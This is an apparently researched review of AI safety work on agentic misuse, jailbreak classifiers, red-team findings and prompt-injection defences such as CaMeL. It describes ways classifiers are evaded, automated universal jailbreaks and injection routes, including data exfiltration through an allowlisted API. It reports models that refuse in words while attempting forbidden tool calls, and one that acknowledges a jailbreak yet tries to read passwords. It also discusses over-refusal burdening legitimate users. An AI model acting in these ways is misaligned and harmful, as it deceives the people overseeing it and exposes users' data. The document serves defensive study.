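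Most safety tests check only what a model writes to the user. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether agents that refuse in text also avoid the forbidden action. The study gave six leading models simulated tools for work in medicine, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, a user tried to get restricted data in seven scenarios, sometimes with a jailbreak and sometimes by simply asking, and made legitimate requests in two others. The study varied the system prompt, the wording of the request and whether a separate control monitored or blocked tool calls. After exclusions, 17,420 runs remained.

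A program checked every tool call against fixed rules. This table shows the share of runs with a restricted request in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral system prompt | Prompt stressing safety | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
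| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Adding a few sentences about safety to the system prompt helped every model, but the same model could look safe or dangerous depending on their wording. DeepSeek did better when encouraged to use tools, mainly because it then used them less, for unknown reasons.

Cartagena and Teixeira also attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools, since it made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. This comparison may be unfair to Claude, because making no call is often the right response to a request for restricted data, and excluding those runs removes many successful refusals.

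Even with the prompt that stressed safety, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times in its final message, and 211 of those refusals followed a forbidden call. For Claude, 7% did. Some of these models may have looked up the data and then decided not to share it, which is less serious than claiming to refuse while carrying out the request. Even then, the agent had opened the records, and anyone who read only its reply would have thought it hadn't.

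#### Naming the risk and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort 4,972 unsafe runs into four kinds: the model complied without resistance, added a refusal or disclaimer while acting, reasoned that compliance was correct, or acknowledged the risk but acted anyway. They call the last kind "rationalized abdication", and it accounted for 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs. GPT-5.2 most often added a refusal or disclaimer while acting (432 of 900), and DeepSeek most often complied without resistance (39%).

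In one example, a user told Claude to play a character who ignores security policy. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and listed reasons not to go along with it. It then concluded that the tools had their own access controls, which could check whether the user had permission, and tried to read four passwords and access keys. A separate control blocked the attempts. If an operator had relaxed the controls because it trusted the model to refuse, nothing would have blocked those attempts.

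The counts are only a rough guide, because nobody checked the keyword sorting against independent human labels. Cartagena and Teixeira call the sorting exploratory. It put 629 of 636 unsafe legal runs in the category for acknowledging the risk, perhaps because words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" are common in any legal conversation.

Blocking forbidden calls didn't detectably reduce how often models attempted them, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. With the neutral prompt, blocking did reduce the share of runs that exposed personal data in the reply, by 6 to 31 points.

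Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models' words and actions differ because developers have mostly trained models to refuse in text, while the choice of a tool call may depend on partly separate processes inside the model. If so, this is another case of safety training covering less than the model can do. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by examining the models' activations.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

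Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice a trick. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 models became more robust in some settings when they used more computing power to answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

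Longer reasoning helped models resist some attacks. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring planted instructions about 35% of the time to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. But longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because harmful requests are often ambiguous. In the other tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as one to ignore any instructions in a document, and longer reasoning made the model more likely to apply it. A model deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous may have no such rule. If they are right, developers could get more from reasoning by training models to check requests against a written safety policy. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Guan and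 colleagues in which explicit reasoning about safety improved refusals.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) provide some evidence from frontier models, the most capable of their time. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, they put nine of these models under pressure over several turns, and most were significantly more consistent than models without reasoning. But staying consistent under pressure isn't the same as refusing a harmful request. Reasoning also creates new weaknesses. Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) all describe how it can be misled, disrupted or exposed.

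Reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful request, but Claude's failures in *Mind the GAP* show that recognising one isn't always enough. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in the activations of much smaller models.

### What has improved?

The 2023 success rates don't describe today's frontier models, since developers have had three years to train against those attacks. Training against a particular attack can work well, as Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play showed. Such training is less reliable against new attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adaptive attacks.

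Frontier models have so far improved most clearly at resisting prompt injection, with attacks succeeding far less often on Claude Opus 4.7 than on the models of 2025. That doesn't show how much better the same models have become at refusing a determined user. A model can resist prompt injection by learning to ignore instructions from an untrusted source, but the instructions in a jailbreak come from the user, whom it normally has to obey.

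Small open-weight models now rarely comply with encoded requests. Coalson and Hong tried three simple ways of disguising the text, and these succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average, even before they added their defence. Better safety training may be the reason, but these models may also be too weak to decode the requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. If the models are too weak, the attacks could start working again on more capable ones.

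The research on refusal directions also comes mostly from small open-weight models, because outsiders can't examine the activations of most frontier models. The developers of those models can, so they could test whether refusal there also depends on a single direction. Until they publish such tests, fail-closed training remains untested on frontier systems, though its results are promising in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

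## How well do classifiers and monitoring stop misuse?

Safety training leaves gaps, so developers of the most capable models add separate classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. These classifiers mainly target the *universal jailbreak*, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps. A novice who can't tell good advice from bad needs reliable help with nearly all of them, so a single harmful answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

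Safeguards that block only some answers can still make a process with many steps hard to complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time at each step. If a process needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the attacker's chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker may find missing answers elsewhere, so the true protection is probably weaker.

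### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. The classifiers need both lists because a classifier that learned only from forbidden content would block too many harmless questions.

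The developers then turn the rules into training examples:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and train a language model to separate the harmful examples from the rest.

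When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

The 2025 system used two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer as the model wrote it. The answer was checked during writing because users see the text appear word by word and won't wait for a check at the end. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and the estimates after three passages were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65, the user would see roughly the first two passages and part of the third.

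### What 3,000 hours of attacks found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. To earn up to $15,000 per successful report, the attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that they spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours trying. None of the 113 reports got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

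In many of the best reports, attackers had exploited the marking scheme more than they had defeated the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. One attack seemed to succeed completely only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

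The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifier models. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing required.

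These two sets of results describe different systems. The human attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, and nobody in the study attacked the practical version in the same way. The practical version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, the false positive rate was about 1.7%.

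### A cheap check before an expensive one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get past the two-classifier design by keeping either classifier from seeing the whole exchange. They spread a request through harmless text, or had the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a set of hard science questions without a disguise, 49% with one and 32% with another. The difference between the two disguised scores suggests that attackers could find other disguises that weaken the model even less.

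Anthropic's remedy was a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a check that uses less compute in front of it. This first check can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are only passed to the classifier for closer review.

In the final version, the low-compute check is a *linear probe*, which multiplies activations that the guarded model computes anyway by learned weights and adds up the results. Zhao and colleagues' defence is similar in that it reads a model's own harmfulness signal. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set it off.

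The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe's predictions overlap less with those of the full classifier than another separate classifier's do, so the pair catches more attacks than two separate classifiers would. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
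|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a full one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a full classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. A flaw counted as serious if an attack got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the first design cost about as much to run as the 2025 system.

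The saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 flaws in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

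### How long does an expert need?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' safeguards and reports the flaws to the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The time this takes varies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the red team, also compares kinds of misuse on the same model. In 2026 the team spent six hours on a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder.

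| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |

Testers took about 40 times as long to break the later of the two models in the biological test. They only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the earlier one, but had to develop a new attack for the later one. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort the developer put into its defences. A model's capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

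The testers who broke in within a working day are specialists, and AISI expects novices to take far longer. The testers may also know more than an outsider would. Penligent, a security vendor that summarises OpenAI's published results, notes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. But the testers had extensive inside information about the safeguards. OpenAI reproduced and fixed those specific attacks, but new ones may still be possible. It also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify the final fix.

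Automation can replace many hours of expert work. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on GPT-5. The attack on Anthropic's system cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. After the researchers also improved their prompts, answers to new harmful questions scored 68% on average for technical detail. The attack on GPT-5's classifier cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries, and the average score was 76%.

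The $330 leaves out most of what the attack required. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The test accounts were also exempt from bans. An ordinary account that triggered the classifier that often would probably have lost access long before the attack worked, so AISI recommends monitoring patterns across many requests.

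FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures how much it costs to find a jailbreak with a toolkit of known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for the cyber domain cost $24. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

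AISI's success against GPT-5.6 is consistent with that estimate. FAR.AI's toolkit represents an attacker who does little more than recombine known tricks, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably find many more ways in. The two results suggest that good safeguards can stop low-effort attacks on a model that specialists can still break.

### Why most alarms are false

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier's flags are unreliable. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

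In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Better detection barely helps, since catching all 100 harmful requests would still leave 98% of flags wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise the share of correct flags to about 16%. The detection and false alarm rates used here are close to those of the 2025 classifiers, but the share of requests that are harmful is an assumption. If that share were ten times lower, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

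A flag that is right 2% of the time may be good enough for blocking a single answer, since an innocent user loses only one reply, but it is far too unreliable for banning people. Staff would also struggle to check every flag, since reviewing the 4,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 340 hours.

*Staged checks* partly solve this problem. Suppose a probe passes 5.5% of the million requests, or about 55,000, to a better classifier, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones. If the second classifier catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 550 false alarms, and about 15% of its flags are correct.

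*Account-level review* combines evidence from many requests. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 people who each send 100, and 20 of them send five harmful requests apiece. A reviewer looks only at accounts with three or more flags. Nearly all 20 harmful accounts meet that threshold, along with about 77 innocent ones if false alarms occur at random. The reviewer has fewer than 100 accounts to examine, and about one in five sent harmful requests.

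False alarms tend to fall on people who often ask about sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may be flagged more often than a careful criminal, who can also spread requests over several accounts. *Vetted access* is meant for people like her. The developer checks who she is and where she works, then relaxes the classifier for her account. Once the people with the best reasons to ask sensitive questions have their own route, the developer can also be stricter with everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work. However, anyone who steals her login also gets the relaxed classifier.

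### When the guard is also a language model

Many companies download a *guard model*, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, instead of building their own classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Two of them, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes responded to a harmful prompt by producing harmful content instead of labelling the prompt.

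Unlike a keyword filter, a guard model can answer a request instead of classifying it, because it still works by continuing text and an answer is a natural continuation of a request. Software around the guard can limit the damage by accepting only the expected labels and blocking the request if the guard outputs anything else. Anthropic's output classifier and probe avoid the problem because they produce a number instead of a reply.

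Young also found that scores on published test prompts can be misleading. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it got 91.0% right on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on prompts written for the study. The guard may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may have been harder, since most were disguised as research or business requests. There were also only 145 new prompts, and all but ten were harmful. The IBM guard that sometimes answered prompts had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, so a company that chose by that measure alone would have picked a guard that could produce harmful answers.

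Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, speed and cost. Some were specialised guards. Others were general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers asked to judge whether a text was harmful. The best choice depended on the job:

- For plainly harmful requests and answers, the best systems of both kinds detected 93–96%, and specialised guards were typically about five times as fast.
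- For jailbreaks, general models had higher median detection on three of four datasets and a lower median false alarm rate. But leading commercial models cost 10 to 100 times as much.
- For prompt injection, two specialised detectors did best.

Waibl and colleagues illustrate the choice with two imaginary guards. One detects 95% of harmful requests, costs a dollar per call and takes three seconds. The other detects 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and takes a tenth of a second. On the million requests in the earlier example, the first guard would catch five more harmful requests and cost about $999,000 more, or nearly $200,000 for each extra catch. Hardly anyone would pay that for ordinary moderation, but a company could afford to use the expensive guard on the few requests that a cheap one flags.

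The benchmark is better for comparing guards than for predicting how many false alarms a company will get. Its main set has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, and the researchers left out borderline cases. A guard that flags none of the harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%, or 10,000 per million harmless requests. To choose a threshold, a company would have to run the guard on a large sample of its own traffic.

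### Guarding the most capable hackers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes most of these methods in use together. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, and new classifiers monitor the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models as they generate answers. According to NeuralTrust, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it can continue. Another monitor identifies conversations about cyber or biological topics, and a reasoning model then checks the response against written policy. Other systems look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI also restricts the most sensitive abilities to trusted defenders.

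GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals and improved its safeguards' use of earlier conversations. It also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for those users.

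On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cuts the share of requests that get past refusal from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance, someone who tries ten times would still get past refusal at least once 59% of the time. Astra's safeguards therefore still rely on classifiers to stop what the model doesn't refuse, and on account review to notice someone who keeps trying.

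Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on its generally released models to block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. It reduces these safeguards for outside evaluators and some early partners. Partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without them, and Anthropic is preparing rules for these partners similar to those it set for outside evaluators.

Vetting a user doesn't make the model safer. In the July incidents, trusted evaluators were deliberately running Claude models without cyber safeguards. A classifier that blocks attacks requested by malicious users may also block attacks that a model starts on its own, so a developer who removes it for a trusted partner needs another way to contain the model.

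### Does the burden fall on the wrong people?

A system with a low average refusal rate can still wrongly refuse a few users often. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those come from 1% of users who send 1% of the requests, those users have 5% of their requests wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Anthropic's probe, tested alone, also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

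Cyber security is harder still, because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software may ask the same questions as somebody who wants to exploit it. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It admits that they also hinder legitimate users, so it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This works well for routine questions but not for a researcher whose problem needs the strongest model.

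She would have to apply for vetted access. That is reasonable for someone at a university or a large security firm, who can easily prove what she does. Students, independent researchers and small companies may find it harder, although some of them do valuable defensive work. Developers could reduce this unfairness by offering a quick appeal and by reporting refusal rates for each field, because an overall average doesn't show whether some fields have much higher rates than others.

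### Can't attackers just use an open-weight model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't ban the user or patch the copy. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Removing dangerous material before training may help, but AISI says it is unclear how precisely this can work in practice.

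Poorly guarded closed models create a similar problem. If Claude Fable 5's safeguards block an attacker, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, which is why FAR.AI argues that the whole field is only as secure as its least secure model. That claim is too strong when the better-guarded model can do something the other can't, but for anything both can do, better safeguards on one mostly move the attacker to the other.

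AISI concedes that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that they can delay it, because the most capable systems are usually the first to gain a dangerous ability and cheaper models catch up later. It calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing GPT-5.6 widely. In its tests, the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders have a chance to repair their systems first. This only helps if software companies fix the flaws before a model without safeguards can exploit them.

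## How can an agent be protected from instructions hidden in what it reads?

Misuse classifiers look for users who want something harmful. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the harmful instruction is in something the agent has to read. The Record gives the example of a company whose system screens CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the system may follow that instruction instead of assessing the CV.

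### Why can't the model tell an order from a document?

Older software had a similar flaw called *SQL injection*. An attacker typed a database command into a web form, and the website passed it to the database, which ran it. Programmers learned to send the typed text separately from the website's own command, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of tokens. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an expert at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Chat software puts markers around each part of the sequence, but the markers are tokens too, and they affect the model only because it was trained to respond to them. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore recommends treating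 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

In classical security, a *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a backup program can write to every folder on a company's server, and an employee who isn't allowed to edit the payroll asks it to save his file over the payroll records. The program has permission to write there, so it does. Engineers can fix this by making the program use the employee's permissions instead of its own when it handles his requests.

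An email agent is in the same position as the backup program. It has the user's authority, and a stranger's email can direct how it uses that authority. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) explain why the classical fix doesn't carry over. The fix requires the deputy to identify whose request it is handling, which a model can't do reliably when instructions and data share a channel. Testing can't make up for this, because test runs without failures only put an upper limit on how often the agent fails.

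### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions in descending order as system, developer, user and tool. Emails and web pages that an agent fetches arrive as tool messages, which rank lowest. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure that starts with every possible answer and works down the list. At each level, it keeps only the answers that satisfy the instructions there, unless that would leave no answers, in which case it ignores that level's instructions. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no answer satisfies both, so the model refuses.

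Taken literally, this procedure doesn't protect against planted instructions that are compatible with all higher-priority ones. An assistant asked to reply to a supplier can also follow a planted instruction to forward a bid file to a stranger. Under the procedure, it should do both unless someone with higher authority has told it to ignore orders in emails. Operators therefore need to state that rule.

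Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. The tasks were simple, such as including a particular word or keeping a password secret, so a short program could grade every answer. Another model wrote conflicting instructions, tried them on GPT-5-Mini as it trained, and revised them. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure. Without those tasks, the model refused harmless requests far more often.

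The researchers then paid 127 people to attack both the original model and the trained one, and let them keep refining their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained one. Having a second copy of the model check each answer lowered the 11.7% to 7.1%. The training also made the model's chat answers somewhat worse, reducing its win rate against an older OpenAI model from 71% to 66%.

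These attackers worked on the kinds of task the model had trained on, so the figures may overstate its resistance. It resisted all the planted instructions in a fixed set of OpenAI's own attacks, up from 44%, but improved only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, though the checker slowed the increase.

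### Scanning what the tools return

The harness can also have a classifier inspect each tool result before the model reads it. Anthropic does this in its coding agent and in Cowork, its agent for office work, and finds that a small, fast model can do the inspection. It advises companies to scan results from trusted tools too. An audited connector to a code-sharing site can still deliver a file in which a stranger has planted instructions, and an online tool can change after someone approves it.

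Scanning has to happen before the model reads the text, which slows the agent down. Anthropic calls scanning imperfect and publishes no figure for how many injections it catches. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did badly against adaptive attackers, and one also nearly halved an agent's success at ordinary work.

Scanning for instructions also misses attacks that contain none. If a fraudster emails the building firm an ordinary invoice with his own account number on it, there is no instruction to detect, and the harm comes from the agent acting on false information.

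### Planning before reading

A designer can keep all outside text away from the model that decides what to do, instead of trying to recognise bad text. Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models for this purpose in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Google DeepMind developed the idea in its 2025 CaMeL design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

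Suppose the building firm's estimator asks her assistant to find the delivery address in a client's latest email and send it to the driver. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends it to the driver.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model can't read.
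3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the email keeps the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies. If a call would break one, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, as TechSpot describes.

A line in the email telling the assistant to forward the bid file can't add a step to the program, because it was complete before any model read the email.

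The email can still affect the values that the program uses. The reading model might return an attacker's address instead of the client's, and the program would send it to the driver. If the reading model also handles private notes, it might copy them into a reply that the program was always going to send. The labels and policies are meant to prevent such cases. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses the split with and without labels. In its example, the split alone lets private notes leak. Adding labels prevents this however the reading model behaves, unless the attacker can see the full contents of blocked requests, which can reveal something about the notes. Seeing only the name of the blocked tool reveals nothing about them.

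#### What happens when agents delegate to each other?

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals, by dividing its tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attacked tasks per model and design:

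| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all of the benchmark's fixed attacks with no added defence, so the benchmark can't show how much CaMeL adds to the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking this result as proof of immunity. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design rules out a whole type of attack. The researchers also tested CaMeL without security policies, so these results cover changes to the plan but not leaks through permitted steps.

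When CaMeL protected each agent separately, every successful attack exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The instruction never reached the coordinator's planning model, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into a request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, protecting each agent separately can't rule it out in any such system with an untrusted tool.

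Their extension gives each request two parts, an instruction that the next agent's planner can read and a set of values that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Outside data can still determine which branch of an existing plan runs, but it can't create a new branch.

#### What does the separation cost?

On 112 professional tasks in another benchmark, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Extending the protection across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable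 results. If models keep getting better at planning, the reduction should continue to shrink.

Better planning won't help with every task. If the estimator tells her assistant to do whatever the architect's email asks, nobody can write the plan without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. Some designers openly accept it, including the 11 researchers whose paper Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

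*CapLite* (2026) measures the effects of one such constraint in a related design for small models. A component called the mediator prevents values that the agent has read from filling sensitive parts of a tool call. Removing it raised success on ordinary tasks by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks then succeeded, with at least one success on each of the eight models tested. Removing the mediator might be worthwhile for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but probably not for one that makes payments.

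Task success rates can also obscure how much a design relies on the user. An agent might complete nearly every task by asking the user to approve each doubtful step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much an agent can do without such help.

### Taking away one of three things

CaMeL requires a purpose-built interpreter. A company with an ordinary agent can instead check what the agent has access to. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent lacks any one of them, an attacker can't get it to send them private data.

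The building firm's assistant has all three, since it can open the bid folder, read strangers' emails and send mail. The firm could block its access to the bid folder, let it read mail only from known contacts or let it send mail only to colleagues. It could also run two assistants, one that reads strangers' mail and one that handles bids, as long as neither passes text to the other. None of these measures depends on recognising an attack, but each stops the assistant from doing something useful.

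The rule addresses theft, but an agent with no outward channel could still follow an instruction in an email to delete the bid folder. Listing every outward channel is also harder than it looks.

#### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and a proxy lets it connect only to addresses on an allowlist. The list includes Anthropic's programming interface, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could use this connection to steal data. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy allowed the uploads because they went to an approved address, so the data got out even though,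 as Anthropic describes it, the sandbox worked perfectly.

Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact, but they now think of each entry as granting every function available at that address. In this case, those functions included uploading files to anybody's account. If the building firm approved a file-sharing site so that its assistant could download drawings, the assistant could also upload files to anybody's account there.

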